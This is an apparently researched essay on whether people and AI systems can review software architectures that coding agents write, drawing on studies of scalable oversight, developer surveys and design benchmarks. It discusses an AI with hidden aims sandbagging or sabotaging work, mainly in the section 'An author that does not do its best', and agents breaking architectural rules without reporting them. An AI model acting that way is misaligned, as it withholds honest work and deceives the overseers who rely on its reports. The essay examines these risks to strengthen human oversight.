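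Some consequences take years to appear, and a test can only imitate them. A team can upgrade a small program from a two-year-old version of a framework to the current one. This shows how much work past upgrades caused, but the framework's makers may be more or less careful in future. To imitate staff turnover, the team can ask a programmer from another project to make a change using only the documents. That would reveal some gaps in the documents, but not the effects of ten years of patches by several groups of programmers. Shopify also could not have learned from a test in 2020 that coding agents would later make it cheaper to build each app twice.

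### Rival versions built by coding agents

Teams have usually had too little time and money to build several versions of a system just to compare them. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) argues that agents now make this practical because they can produce several quite different prototypes much faster and more cheaply. Stakeholders can then choose the best one and discard the rest. Agents also reduce the work of writing simulations and performance tests.

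In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, a 2025 study, 12 survey respondents described agents as suitable for prototypes or small projects, and none described them as unsuitable. For high-level plans such as architecture, 13 called agents suitable and 23 called them unsuitable. Letting agents build a prototype of each design while people decide between them would fit both results.

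A reviewer could have the same agent build each rival design five times and put every version through the same load tests, injected faults and trial changes. If all five versions of one design did better, luck in a single build would be an unlikely explanation. This method could also avoid the problem with Shopify's two Point of Sale apps, which different people built for different devices. No study from 2026 appears to have tested whether comparing agent-built versions helps reviewers choose a better architecture.

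The comparison could still be wrong. If the agent is better at using a popular framework than an unfamiliar one, the comparison partly measures the agent's skill. The agent may also make the same mistake in every version, much as programmers working separately did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. For example, if it assumes that the other bank always replies, ten versions of a payment system could all pass the reviewer's tests but lose money when a reply doesn't arrive. The versions would also be new, so they could not show how either design holds up after years of use.

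A study could give some reviewers two written designs and give others the same designs with working prototypes. Researchers would need to choose designs for systems that companies had already run for several years, so that they knew which had worked better. They would also need to check that neither the reviewers nor the agent recognised the systems.

### Choosing what to test

Anyone using any of these methods has to decide which scenarios to consider, which is difficult even for specialists. The furnace comparison, for example, covered burnt-out power supplies and intruders, but not a network failure or whether the servers could keep up with their work.

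Reviewers can use other people's experience to some extent, from ATAM's lists of questions, stakeholders' scenarios, incident reports and company checklists. But these sources mostly cover what has gone wrong before, and a reviewer can't tell from a long list which items matter for this system. If the reviewer picks the wrong ten scenarios out of 200, the design may pass all ten and still be dangerous.

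Useful experience can come from using a system as well as from building one. An engineer who has moved a hospital to a new record system would probably think to test the months when staff use both the old and new systems. A nurse who has worked on a ward during such a move might also think of this, while a programmer who has built only new systems might not.

Researchers could measure how much of a builder's advantage comes from choosing scenarios. They could give builders and non-builders the design of a system whose later failures are known, and ask them to list the scenarios they would test. Both groups would then receive the same complete list and judge how the design would handle each scenario. If the non-builders did worse only at making the list, an organisation could have a few experienced engineers choose the scenarios and leave much of the testing to others. If they also did worse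 with the list, the organisation would need experienced people throughout the review.

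## Is checking a design easier than producing it?

If a few experienced engineers chose the scenarios and other people ran the tests, an organisation could review many more designs than its engineers could produce. Some AI researchers hope that people can oversee AI in a similar way. They expect AI systems to do work that people cannot do themselves, but think people can still control the results because judging work is easier than doing it.

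### Less time or less skill

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied this idea to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) proposes that AI should do most of this research while people concentrate on evaluating it. Leike argues that in many fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it. His examples include football spectators, who can tell which team is winning, and buyers, who can compare smartphones they could never build.

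"Easier" can mean that checking a design takes less time or less skill than producing it. Leike compares time in academic research, estimating that a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Two committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. However, the reviewers were mostly researchers, so this is weak evidence about people who don't build systems. The agreement is also less impressive if committees reject most papers, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them.

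The smartphone example is better evidence about skill, but buyers can try a phone before they judge it. Leike himself mentions food supplements, which buyers cannot test without a laboratory, and says poor products often flood such markets. He also leaves open whether checking code is easier than writing it if the reviewer cannot run it. If the code might contain a deliberately hidden flaw, he thinks rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw. Architecture reviewers often have nothing to run unless they ask for a prototype.

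Even though checking saves time, reviewers may not be able to keep up. At 12 hours of review for every 1,000 hours of writing, one reviewer could handle the work of about 80 authors. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Filan that if AI did the work of millions of researchers, people could not look at all of it and would miss important bugs. He therefore wants AI to help evaluate it.

### Wentworth's client

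The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubts that people can successfully outsource work they do not understand. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert cannot convince the client that this is impossible.

Clients can make equally impossible requests about software. Suppose the manager of two clinics asks a coding agent for a record system that always shows the same up-to-date records at both sites and lets both sites keep editing them when the connection between them fails. If a nurse at one clinic changes a dose while the connection is down, the other clinic's system will still show the old dose. The agent might explain this conflict, or it might build a system that seems to meet both requirements until the connection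 fails.

Wentworth argues that an ignorant client has trouble at every stage. The client does not know what to ask for, cannot tell an expert from a confident impostor, and may not notice afterwards that the work is bad. Wentworth considers the last problem especially serious because people normally improve their results by seeing what went wrong and trying again. Nobody will fix the record system if the manager thinks it works.

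This does not apply to every failure. The manager could find the problem by having someone disconnect the clinics in a test copy of the system, then ask the agent for something better. A client's ignorance does the most damage when a flaw does not show up in ordinary use and the client does not think to test for it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that most things in his house are bad in ways he did not notice when he bought them. Such faults do not affect sales, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. By contrast, a commenter who, like Wentworth, had not counted examples reported mostly finding unexpected merits when learning more about popular products.

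Wentworth mainly advises clients to learn more about the field. He thinks even incomplete knowledge usually helps, because a client who knows of more ways to fail is more likely to notice one. This supports requiring reviewers to know the field, but not necessarily to have built systems themselves. Someone who had never built one but had read about what happens when connections fail could recognise that the manager's request was impossible. A later review below Wentworth's essay adds that people find it easier to understand an idea than to invent it.

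### What one example can prove

How easy it is to check a claim about a design depends partly on the claim's logical form. Suppose a hospital must complete six jobs to move its records to a new system. The jobs take 7, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 4 hours, and two engineers can do them in any order, one engineer to a job. An agent says the engineers can finish within 15 hours if one takes the jobs of 7, 4 and 4 hours and the other takes those of 6, 5 and 4 hours. Each total is 15, so the claim is true if the estimates are right.

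The reviewer needed only one example because the claim was that a suitable schedule exists. Forty jobs could be divided between two engineers in more than a trillion ways. Good methods do not have to try them all, but finding a suitable schedule could still take much more work than adding up the hours in one somebody else has found.

Now suppose the agent says that the new system will never refuse a login, however the hospital's 2,000 staff arrive. The server handles 50 logins a second, queues up to 400 more people and refuses anyone beyond that. If the staff log in evenly over a minute, about 33 arrive each second, and the server handles them all. This doesn't prove the claim, because the staff might arrive in some other pattern. One pattern that fails is enough to disprove it. If all 2,000 try to log in evenly over ten seconds, the server handles 500, keeps 400 waiting and refuses the other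 1,100.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers can finish within 15 hours | One schedule that does so | A proof that no schedule does |
| The server will never refuse a login | A proof that covers every pattern of arrivals | One pattern that leads to a refusal |

Claims that something never happens can also have short proofs. For example, two engineers cannot finish six jobs totaling 30 hours of work in 14 hours, because they have only 28 hours between them. But nobody can rely on finding such a proof, and a thousand successful tests do not replace it.

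Computer scientists have a precise version of this distinction. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The newsletter Computer Things points out that this definition requires no such evidence for "no" answers. Problems that a computer can solve quickly form the class P. Leike cites the common but unproven belief that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make checking an answer to those problems easier than finding one.

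*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short essay, argues that the belief that checking is easier than producing applies only to problems whose answers are easy to check. In its counterexample, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

### Rejecting what nobody can verify

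A commenter on the essay replied that people who delegate work do not have to judge every possible result. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a submitted program will ever stop can send it back. The commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

In Kazman and colleagues' furnace comparison, whether a single server met the jitter limit depended on the exact network speed, whereas two servers met it with more than ten seconds to spare. A reviewer who could not determine the network speed could ask for the design with the larger margin.

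The reviewer can also ask for a design that makes the proof easier. If the hospital's server had room for 2,000 people to wait, and each person could have only one request in progress, no pattern of arrivals could overflow the queue. The reviewer would have to check that there are at most 2,000 staff and that the program never sends a second request when an answer is slow, instead of imagining how different mornings might go. The design might still be unacceptable because, if everyone logged in at once, the last person would wait 40 seconds.

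Another commenter noted that many websites do not let users submit page code because it is hard to verify that the code is harmless. Instead, they offer a simpler way to format text, which cannot do as much damage. Similarly, a hospital could allow only one service to change drug doses. A reviewer would then have one service to examine instead of 20, though the rule might make some future functions slower to build.

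A reviewer can also ask the author for evidence along with the design. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a formal version of the claim that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking statements someone has supplied. No general method can tell whether a program stops, but Computer Things notes that if the author says it stops within a certain number of steps, a reviewer can run it for that long and see. The difficulty is choosing what to prove. Wentworth says that writing down what he wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program, and that he may not understand what he wants well enough to write it down at all.

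Sending designs back protects reviewers who know they are unsure, but not those who are confident and wrong. A manager who has never thought about a failed connection has no reason to reject the clinics' record system. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* made this distinction and guessed that good reviewers rarely overlook something while feeling sure, but non-builders may do so more often.

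Repeated submissions also make a reviewer's approval less reliable. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that if people reward proposals that look good to a reviewer, they also reward ones that fool the reviewer. This can happen even if the author doesn't intend to fool anyone. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous designs, and an agent submits 20 versions of a dangerous design without removing the danger. If each version had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would is about 88%. The real figure would probably be lower because the versions would resemble one another, but reviewers should still know how many versions came before the one they approve.

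### Asking another AI to find the flaw

A claim that a design has a flaw is often easy to check, because one example may be enough to prove it. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) proposes having one AI write a program and another point out possible bugs. A person who could not find a bug in a large program may be able to confirm it when told which input causes it and which line is wrong. In the hospital's case, a second AI might say that the server refuses logins if 2,000 people try to sign in within ten seconds. A reviewer who did not build the system could check this with arithmetic or a load test.

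Leike reports that people checking summaries of texts found about 50% more flaws when an AI gave them written criticisms, but summaries are much easier to check than a software system. He accepts that the AI might not find every problem in a program. If engineers fix a flaw the AI reported and it then finds no others, the reviewer has good reason to be more confident but no proof that the design is safe.

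In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one participant said they had never seen a software weakness that was hard to recognise once pointed out, and asked for examples. They were talking about security, where a doubter can ask for a demonstration. Criticisms of architecture can be much harder to confirm. If one AI says that the structure of a bank's payment system will make changes slow in five years and another denies it, a reviewer who did not build the system may be unable to tell which is right. A trial change could help, but the two AIs may also disagree about which changes the bank will need.

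### Dividing an architecture into checkable parts

Some commenters on Wentworth's essay argued that non-experts can delegate difficult work if they can recognize a successful result and describe it clearly enough to offer a reward for it, and if somebody is capable of doing the work. For example, President Kennedy could not have designed a moon rocket, but he could see whether astronauts landed on the moon and came back. If a project as a whole does not meet these conditions, a non-expert may be able to divide it into parts that do.

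In the same discussion, someone described an uncle who runs a septic business and hired a developer to write a simple customer-tracking app. The uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he could not tell which developers were competent without paying each one to build the whole app. Coding agents should reduce this problem, since building another version now takes much less time and money, but they do not help a client who cannot tell which version is better.

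A hospital could test whether a new record system opens drug charts within two seconds when 2,000 staff are logged in, recovers within a minute when a server fails, and lets engineers restore yesterday's records from a backup. A reviewer who did not build the system could watch these tests and understand the results.

However, the same version of the system has to pass every test. Otherwise, an engineer could weaken the encryption to make the charts open faster, then strengthen it before the security test. One commenter compared this difficulty to designing a medical test. It is easy to design one that never misses a sick person, by calling everyone sick, or one that never gives a false alarm, by calling nobody sick, but it is much harder to avoid both errors.

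Dividing the system into its components causes other problems. Suppose it has 20 services and each passes its own tests. Any combination of them might still fail together, so there are 1,048,576 combinations of working and failed services. At ten minutes a test, trying them all would take about 20 years. Testing only the 190 pairs would take about 32 hours, but somebody would have to decide whether failures of three services matter. An engineer who knew that five of the services depended on one database would test those five together.

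Whoever divides the work makes some of the most important architectural decisions, because they choose the parts and how the parts communicate. Suppose a manager hires one contractor for payments and another for refunds. Each service may do what the manager asked for, but if neither has to record what the other has done, a customer could receive the same refund twice. The manager caused this flaw by specifying the services that way, and may still approve both.

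It may also be hard to tell later which part was bad. Wentworth gives the example of a product that works only if each of 100 workers does their job correctly. If it fails, finding out who made the mistake could be a large project. Software usually leaves better records, but the cause can still be hard to find when several services together make a system slow.

An architecture review is therefore easy to divide among reviewers when it checks things such as speed under a known load or recovery from a listed failure. Ease of change is hard to review this way because it depends on how the parts fit together and on requests nobody has made yet. The hospital can divide the work among non-experts more safely if someone who understands the whole system has chosen the divisions and the final tests.

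### Kinds of evaluation

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can evaluate it, rather than by how hard it is to do. Architecture can belong to any of the three, depending on what the reviewer has to judge.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Comparable judgement about a design |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | By whether a clear measurement improves | Whether drug charts open faster |
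| Normal science | By experiments, predictions and mathematics, which need interpretation | Why the system slows down on Monday mornings |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing, because there is no adequate test yet | Whether the structure will suit the hospital in ten years |

Whether a question belongs in the conceptual category depends on when people have to judge it. Carlsmith includes forecasts because nobody can look up the right answer in time. The hospital will know much more in ten years about whether the system's structure was suitable, but it has to approve the design now. Engineers can move part of the question into normal science with prototypes and trial changes, for example by measuring how many services they would have to alter to add a new kind of patient record.

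Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can test by experiment. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling disagreements in fields such as philosophy and forecasting. If he is right, AI-written architectures should be hardest to oversee where designers get the slowest feedback from experience.

When people cannot judge work directly, they can consider who produced it and how. A reader who does not understand a physics textbook can look at its authors' reputations and at who reviewed it. Carlsmith suggests studying how AI systems behave on problems that people can check, to learn how far to trust them on harder ones. A hospital could ask an agent to predict how long the next 20 changes to its system will take and compare the predictions with the results. A good record would give the hospital some reason to trust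 the agent's other forecasts, but an agent that is right about the next month could still be wrong about the next ten years.

Carlsmith also doubts that help from AI can make up for every gap in knowledge. He thinks a large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate a new result in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AIs debate it. String theory is an extreme case, though. Reviewing a hospital's record system requires less specialised knowledge, and no experiment has established at what point between these two cases this kind of help stops being enough.

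### Producing well and judging well

Whether good builders can judge designs also matters, because organisations may assume that a person or AI that builds well will also review well. The most direct recent evidence concerns proposals for AI safety research, not software designs, so it shows at most that the ability to produce work and the ability to judge it can differ.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could pick the better of two research proposals written by another model. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals from one to five, first alone, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in their judgements and the scores differed by at least two points.

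| Whose choices | Agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|
| Experienced researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Near 50%, the result expected from guessing |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at long practical tasks, but they did little or no better than chance here. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

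The researchers all had experience in the field, but their agreement was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% afterwards, when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident judgements. This estimate compared researchers from different discussions, so the rise was not merely the result of partners persuading each other. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. An organisation could use the same procedure for architecture reviews by having reviewers score a design alone and then discuss their differences.

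The labels in *TASTE* are researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The study also did not test whether the models that judged badly could write good proposals. A commenter on the paper calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that both the researchers and the models needed more time.

### An author that does not do its best

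Reviewers usually assume that the author was trying to produce a good design. Carlsmith warns that an AI with hidden aims might sabotage the research people ask it to do, or withhold good research it could have produced. He also points out that a process good enough to catch an employee's innocent mistakes may not catch bugs the employee is trying to hide.

Withheld work would be especially hard to detect in a design review. An author could submit a design with no serious faults while withholding a much better one. The reviewer would find nothing wrong, because a review against fixed requirements shows only whether a design is good enough. An experienced builder might suspect that a better design was possible. A non-builder could ask an unrelated model or an engineer for another design and compare the two. A clearly better design would prove that the first was not the best available, but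 not that its author had held back.

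## How well can people and machines review architecture written by AI?

Even a coding agent that does its best can produce a design that is hard to review, because it makes many architectural decisions in seconds, often without pointing them out. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for "a todo app with auth", meaning a to-do list with user accounts. The developer gets a database, a login system and a way of putting the program online all at once, with no record of why the agent chose them. A human team might have spent days discussing these choices.

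### Decisions nobody announced

Some of these decisions come before the agent writes any code. The template it starts from may already contain a framework and a database. If it divides the job among several sub-agents and gives each its own files, that division can become the boundary between the system's parts. Where nobody has set rules, the agent uses what was common in its training data. Konrad and colleagues note that three popular app-building tools, Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, all use the same web technologies by default. A company can easily hire people who know these technologies, but a security hole in one would affect a great many systems.

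Konrad and colleagues had an agent build a customer-service chatbot three times to illustrate how much the wording of a request matters. The agent wrote 141 lines of code when the chatbot only had to answer questions from a list. It wrote 472 lines when the request specified a fixed format for the answers, including code to check the format and try again after a failure. When the request let the chatbot look up accounts and pass customers to a person, the agent wrote 827 lines and added a database. The three requests asked for different functions, although Konrad and colleagues call them the same task, so much of the extra code may have been necessary. The database is more relevant to a reviewer because, by their summary, the request did not mention one. Someone who compared the system with the request might therefore not think to ask how the company would back it up.

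Some of AI's design choices look fine at first. *Context Before Code* (2026), a report on building two systems mainly by instructing AI, describes early versions that ran slow AI calculations synchronously, so the program waited for each one to finish before going on. The prototypes worked but soon became unstable in repeated use. An engineer who had run a similar service might have predicted this from the design, and a reviewer without that experience could have found it with a load test. The report has no comparison group, and human programmers in a hurry make the same mistake.

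On a human team, someone may object to a proposed database because restoring it from a backup took two days last time. An agent's training data may include hundreds of accounts of such failures, but the agent has no memory of what happened at this company. If the developer who gave the instructions is also new to this kind of system, nobody involved has lived with the consequences of a similar choice.

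Konrad and colleagues suggest recording agents' decisions and automatically checking generated code against rules such as "no new database without review". They sketch this approach but do not test it. It would still help reviewers who did not build the software, because they would at least learn that someone had made a decision.

### Approving a design without understanding it

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that writing software exposes gaps in a programmer's understanding that reviewing can leave hidden. Programmers who do not understand a piece of code usually fail when they try to change it. Someone who approves an agent's change after it has passed the automated tests gets no such warning and has to judge their own understanding, which people do badly. In one set of experiments, students overestimated how well they could explain how devices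 such as sewing machines and can openers work. Spinellis thinks people may overrate their grasp of algorithms and architecture in the same way. AI-written code makes this worse because it looks plausible even when it is wrong, and people tend to trust automated advice too much.

This is a reasonable inference from research on other subjects, but nobody in those studies reviewed a software design. Writing code also tests architectural understanding less reliably than Spinellis suggests, because a change can work and still damage the structure, as in Naur's compiler case.

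Spinellis also expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, because judging how well one has done a task takes the same skills as doing it. Neither this nor Ryle's argument about critics shows that people can get those skills only by building systems.

Reviewers can test their understanding by writing down what the system will do in a particular failure before someone runs that case. If the prediction is wrong, the reviewer has misunderstood the design or found a fault in it. An agent can now set up many of these tests in minutes.

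### How developers review agents' work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. More than half (55%) found large changes difficult to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

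Over time, 65% of respondents had also noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, and 41% said agents often produced needlessly elaborate solutions. When reviewing, 53% focused on understanding the approach behind a change. Only 21% relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool, so the person who had instructed the agent may often have been the only reviewer.

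Agents also ask permission to act, for example to change the settings of a database or of the servers that run a system. Such a change matters for architecture but may never appear in the code. A reviewer could read every line of a hospital's record system without learning that an agent had turned off the second copy of the database. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Developers who gave agents more freedom in architecture work were more likely to approve all seven types without close review.

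These are developers' own accounts, and the sample does not represent the profession. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because respondents had finished suspiciously fast. The 69% figure measures people's opinion about volume, not how many flaws they missed. Architecture reviewers rarely work line by line, but if colleagues stop reading the code, fewer people will notice a structural decision that nobody announced.

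Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Since AI-written changes became common in their projects, 78% had seen more changes to review. The researchers also asked how likely respondents were to accept various changes without further explanation if the automatic tests had passed. The table shows the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

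| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that should not alter what the program does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Improving speed | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new function | 11.7% | 7.5% |

Restructuring is the closest of these to architecture, and it shows the largest gap. Reviewers have good reason to be cautious about it, because tests can miss side effects and provide little evidence of whether the new structure is better. However, the question about AI always came second and was specifically about explanation from a human, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of AI authorship.

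More experienced reviewers were no more or less wary of AI-written changes than others. Experience may not help people decide when to be suspicious, but the survey gave reviewers only categories of change. Experienced reviewers might still be better at picking out the dangerous changes from a set of real ones.

Many respondents missed having an author they could question. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how communication had changed, 38% described having to reconstruct the purpose or context of a change, which could include the history of the architecture. Respondents were also more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change if it touched unfamiliar code and had no rationale (46%) or if its AI-written description was vague (65%). Some now ask who will maintain the code after they accept it. A reviewer who has never programmed can ask that too, and would have good reason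 to refuse a change that nobody will maintain.

Neither survey measured whether careful reviewers make better decisions. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals about their methods, but that study will also rely on people's own accounts.

### Good parts, doubtful connections

Experiments on the designs themselves suggest where reviewers should look. In *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the written requirements of 68 software projects and asked for a diagram of a suitable architecture for each. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, each alone and within three agent frameworks, and compared the diagrams with ones people drew for the same projects.

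The models included between 67% and 85% of the components in the human diagrams, depending on the combination of model and framework. They did far worse on the connections between components. The connection score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves out connections or adds ones that are not in the human diagram. No combination scored above 0.18. Extra connections were the most common structural error, at 39% of the total.

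The human diagrams are an imperfect standard, since several designs can suit the same requirements. The 17 student projects in the collection averaged about 23 components but only nine connections, which is too few to join all the components. A model that drew a sensible connection the students had left out would have lost points for it. The requirements were also incomplete. Li and colleagues examined 233 connections that the models had missed and found that 28% could not have been worked out from the text. But counting only connections that followed directly from the requirements still gave a score of about 0.11.

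The contrast is important even if the exact scores are not. A reviewer may find every expected component in an AI's design for a hospital and still miss that all the servers depend on one database. Reviewers who did not build the system are probably more likely to be reassured by a complete list, so it would help them to trace a few events through the diagram, such as a nurse changing a dose while one server is down.

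Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had agents build a working system for managing tasks, comments and notifications. Each service had to keep its own data and communicate with the others only through a shared message channel. Canedo wrote the same specification in five forms, from ordinary prose to precise definitions in a programming language, and ran 90 trials with six models.

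One requirement caused trouble in every form: the system had to notify the person assigned to a task when someone commented on it. The comment service lacked that person's identity, and the rules did not let it call the task service. In the best trials, the part of the system that receives users' requests sent the identity along with the comment. Some agents working from prose broke the rule without reporting it. A user might see the same notification either way, so testing only the notification would not reveal the breach. Someone would have to examine the structure or run a program that checks which services call which.

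The form of the specification made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores varied by only 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The averages for the four weaker models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) varied by between 0.83 and 2.42 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash built only 33% of the required operations from prose, but all of them from the precise definitions. Canedo concludes that a structured specification helps weaker models most. However, GPT-5 varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini, and each combination had only three trials. Stronger models from the same companies have since replaced all six. If the pattern holds, the form of a specification matters less to today's best models, though they still need the rules to be written down.

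More rules may also make an agent's job harder. Canedo cites *Constraint Decay*, an experiment by Dente and colleagues covering 80 tasks and seven models. Adding architectural rules to a fixed specification lowered agents' performance by an average of 30 percentage points. An organisation that gives an agent strict rules should therefore check that the system both follows them and still works.

Good test results do not guarantee a good structure either. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs by 73 models and found that models could differ clearly in how maintainable their code appeared, even when they solved tasks about equally well. The study applied standard measures to separate programs, not whole systems, and Patel and colleagues' trial changes showed how much such measures can miss.

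The choice of judge also affects the results. In Canedo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every system, including its own, while a separate program looked for broken rules. Their verdicts on rule-following were only weakly correlated (0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and each found broken rules that the other missed. Li and colleagues compared an AI judge with three human reviewers on 272 diagrams and found that 73% of its scores were within one point of the humans' scores on a five-point scale. This is a loose measure of agreement, because a judge that gave every diagram a 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4.

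### The proposal to end human code review

If people cannot keep up with agents, one response is to stop asking them to. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace mandatory human inspection for most changes. The argument has three parts:

1. Agents can do everything code review is for, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost and greater speed.
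2. Having agents write code and people review it gives false assurance. People approve changes because they look right and the tests pass, and the queue of changes grows as agents get faster.
3. Human review takes 10–15% of developers' time at large organisations, while the number of defects that only a human would catch is shrinking. The cost therefore now exceeds the benefit.

The surveys give the second part some support, since developers report that they cannot keep up. The evidence for the first part is less direct. Monperrus relies on earlier studies rather than a new experiment. Much of the evidence comes from a benchmark in which agents fix known problems in existing programs. The best agents solved over 70% of them by late 2025. Today's agents are stronger, but fixing a known problem is different from noticing one that nobody has reported. Baig and colleagues' results also suggest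 that a model can be good at long practical tasks but bad at judging proposals.

Monperrus would still have people approve new kinds of architecture, high-risk changes, and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility. Monperrus also considers the objection that only people can tell whether a change suits a system's long-term design, and replies that code review was never good at judging this, because reviewers mostly comment on surface defects and style. Design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews are better places for such questions.

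This fits what reviewers missed in Chromium OS, but a separate architecture review can examine only the decisions sent to it. An agent could add a second database in a change described as "make search faster". If another agent approves the change as routine, the architecture reviewers may not learn about the database until someone has to restore it. The unannounced decisions that Konrad and colleagues describe are the most likely to miss that review.

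Automatic rules could require a person to review any change that adds a database, a framework or a new connection between services. They would not catch damage that builds up slowly. Two hundred small changes, each adding an exception to a bank's payment rules, could make the system very hard to change even if none of them triggered a review. A company that ended human code review would therefore need to review the whole architecture at regular intervals, whether or not anyone had proposed a major change.

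Monperrus doubts that people can find subtle errors in code they did not write, yet the proposal leaves the most consequential decisions to them. This makes sense if judging an architecture differs enough from reading code. A person can follow a scenario through a diagram or watch a server fail in a test without reading 50,000 lines of code. The organisation would depend heavily on how well its people judged architecture, and they might have had little recent practice at building systems.

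Supporters of the proposal can point to large programs that agents have already made reliable. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Dix on a million lines of code that AI translated from one programming language to another and then refined over a couple of months. The program now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix argues that AI can produce highly complex software if people build a system to verify it. Here the developers could compare the new version with the old one, an excellent way to check what a program does. This comparison does not show whether the new structure will be easy to change. It is also impossible when there is no old version, as when a hospital orders a new kind of record system.

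*Who Reviews the Agents?* (2026), a post on the company blog of Hyrax, replies to the view that human review is redundant. It cites a study of 151 Java projects in which adopting agents increased the amount of code without reducing architectural smells, which are signs of poor structure such as two parts that depend on each other. This finding does not refute Monperrus, whose claim is about who should review the code. The number of smells per line also fell if the total stayed the same while the code grew.

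### AI systems that review architecture

Agents can review both code and architecture. *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* tested architecture review on 39 published evaluations, of which 18 used ATAM and 21 used an older method that focuses on ease of change. In each run, four agents played a customer, a manager, an architect and an evaluation team. They worked from a summary of the system and produced a list of scenarios and risks, which the researchers compared with the human evaluators' findings.

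Two of the researchers rated the results from one to five. The table shows their average ratings for the ATAM evaluations. Completeness is how many of the important risks in the human report the agents also found.

| Model | Relevance | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

An agent run took between two and seven minutes on average and cost about 40 cents with the most expensive model, whereas a human ATAM evaluation takes three or four person-weeks. The agents' output also included a few points that people had missed. For example, the original evaluators of a military simulation called Wargame 2000 had not considered how long realistic missile simulations would take to run, but one model's output included that question.

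Their main weakness was deciding what mattered. They often ranked small details, such as mismatched software versions, above structural problems, and they listed many risks that were technically valid but unimportant to the business. An experienced architect could quickly delete these, but a non-builder who received 60 risks might spend a week on ten that don't matter. The help may therefore be least useful to non-builders, who need it most.

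The test was also easier than a real review. People had already condensed each system into a clear description, and the "customer" was another agent that knew only what was in the text. For some ATAM cases, people had also done part of the difficult work of choosing scenarios, because the input included drafts from the original evaluation. The agents did noticeably better with these drafts. The published evaluations may also have been in the models' training data. The agents' reports shared few words with the originals, which makes copying unlikely, but the models could still have learned the conclusions.

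The researchers recommend having the agents write a first draft that a human architect then corrects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 65 practitioners in *Using LLMs in Software Design*. Early detection of design flaws was among the benefits practitioners valued most when using AI models in design, and their most significant complaint was that the answers were too long.

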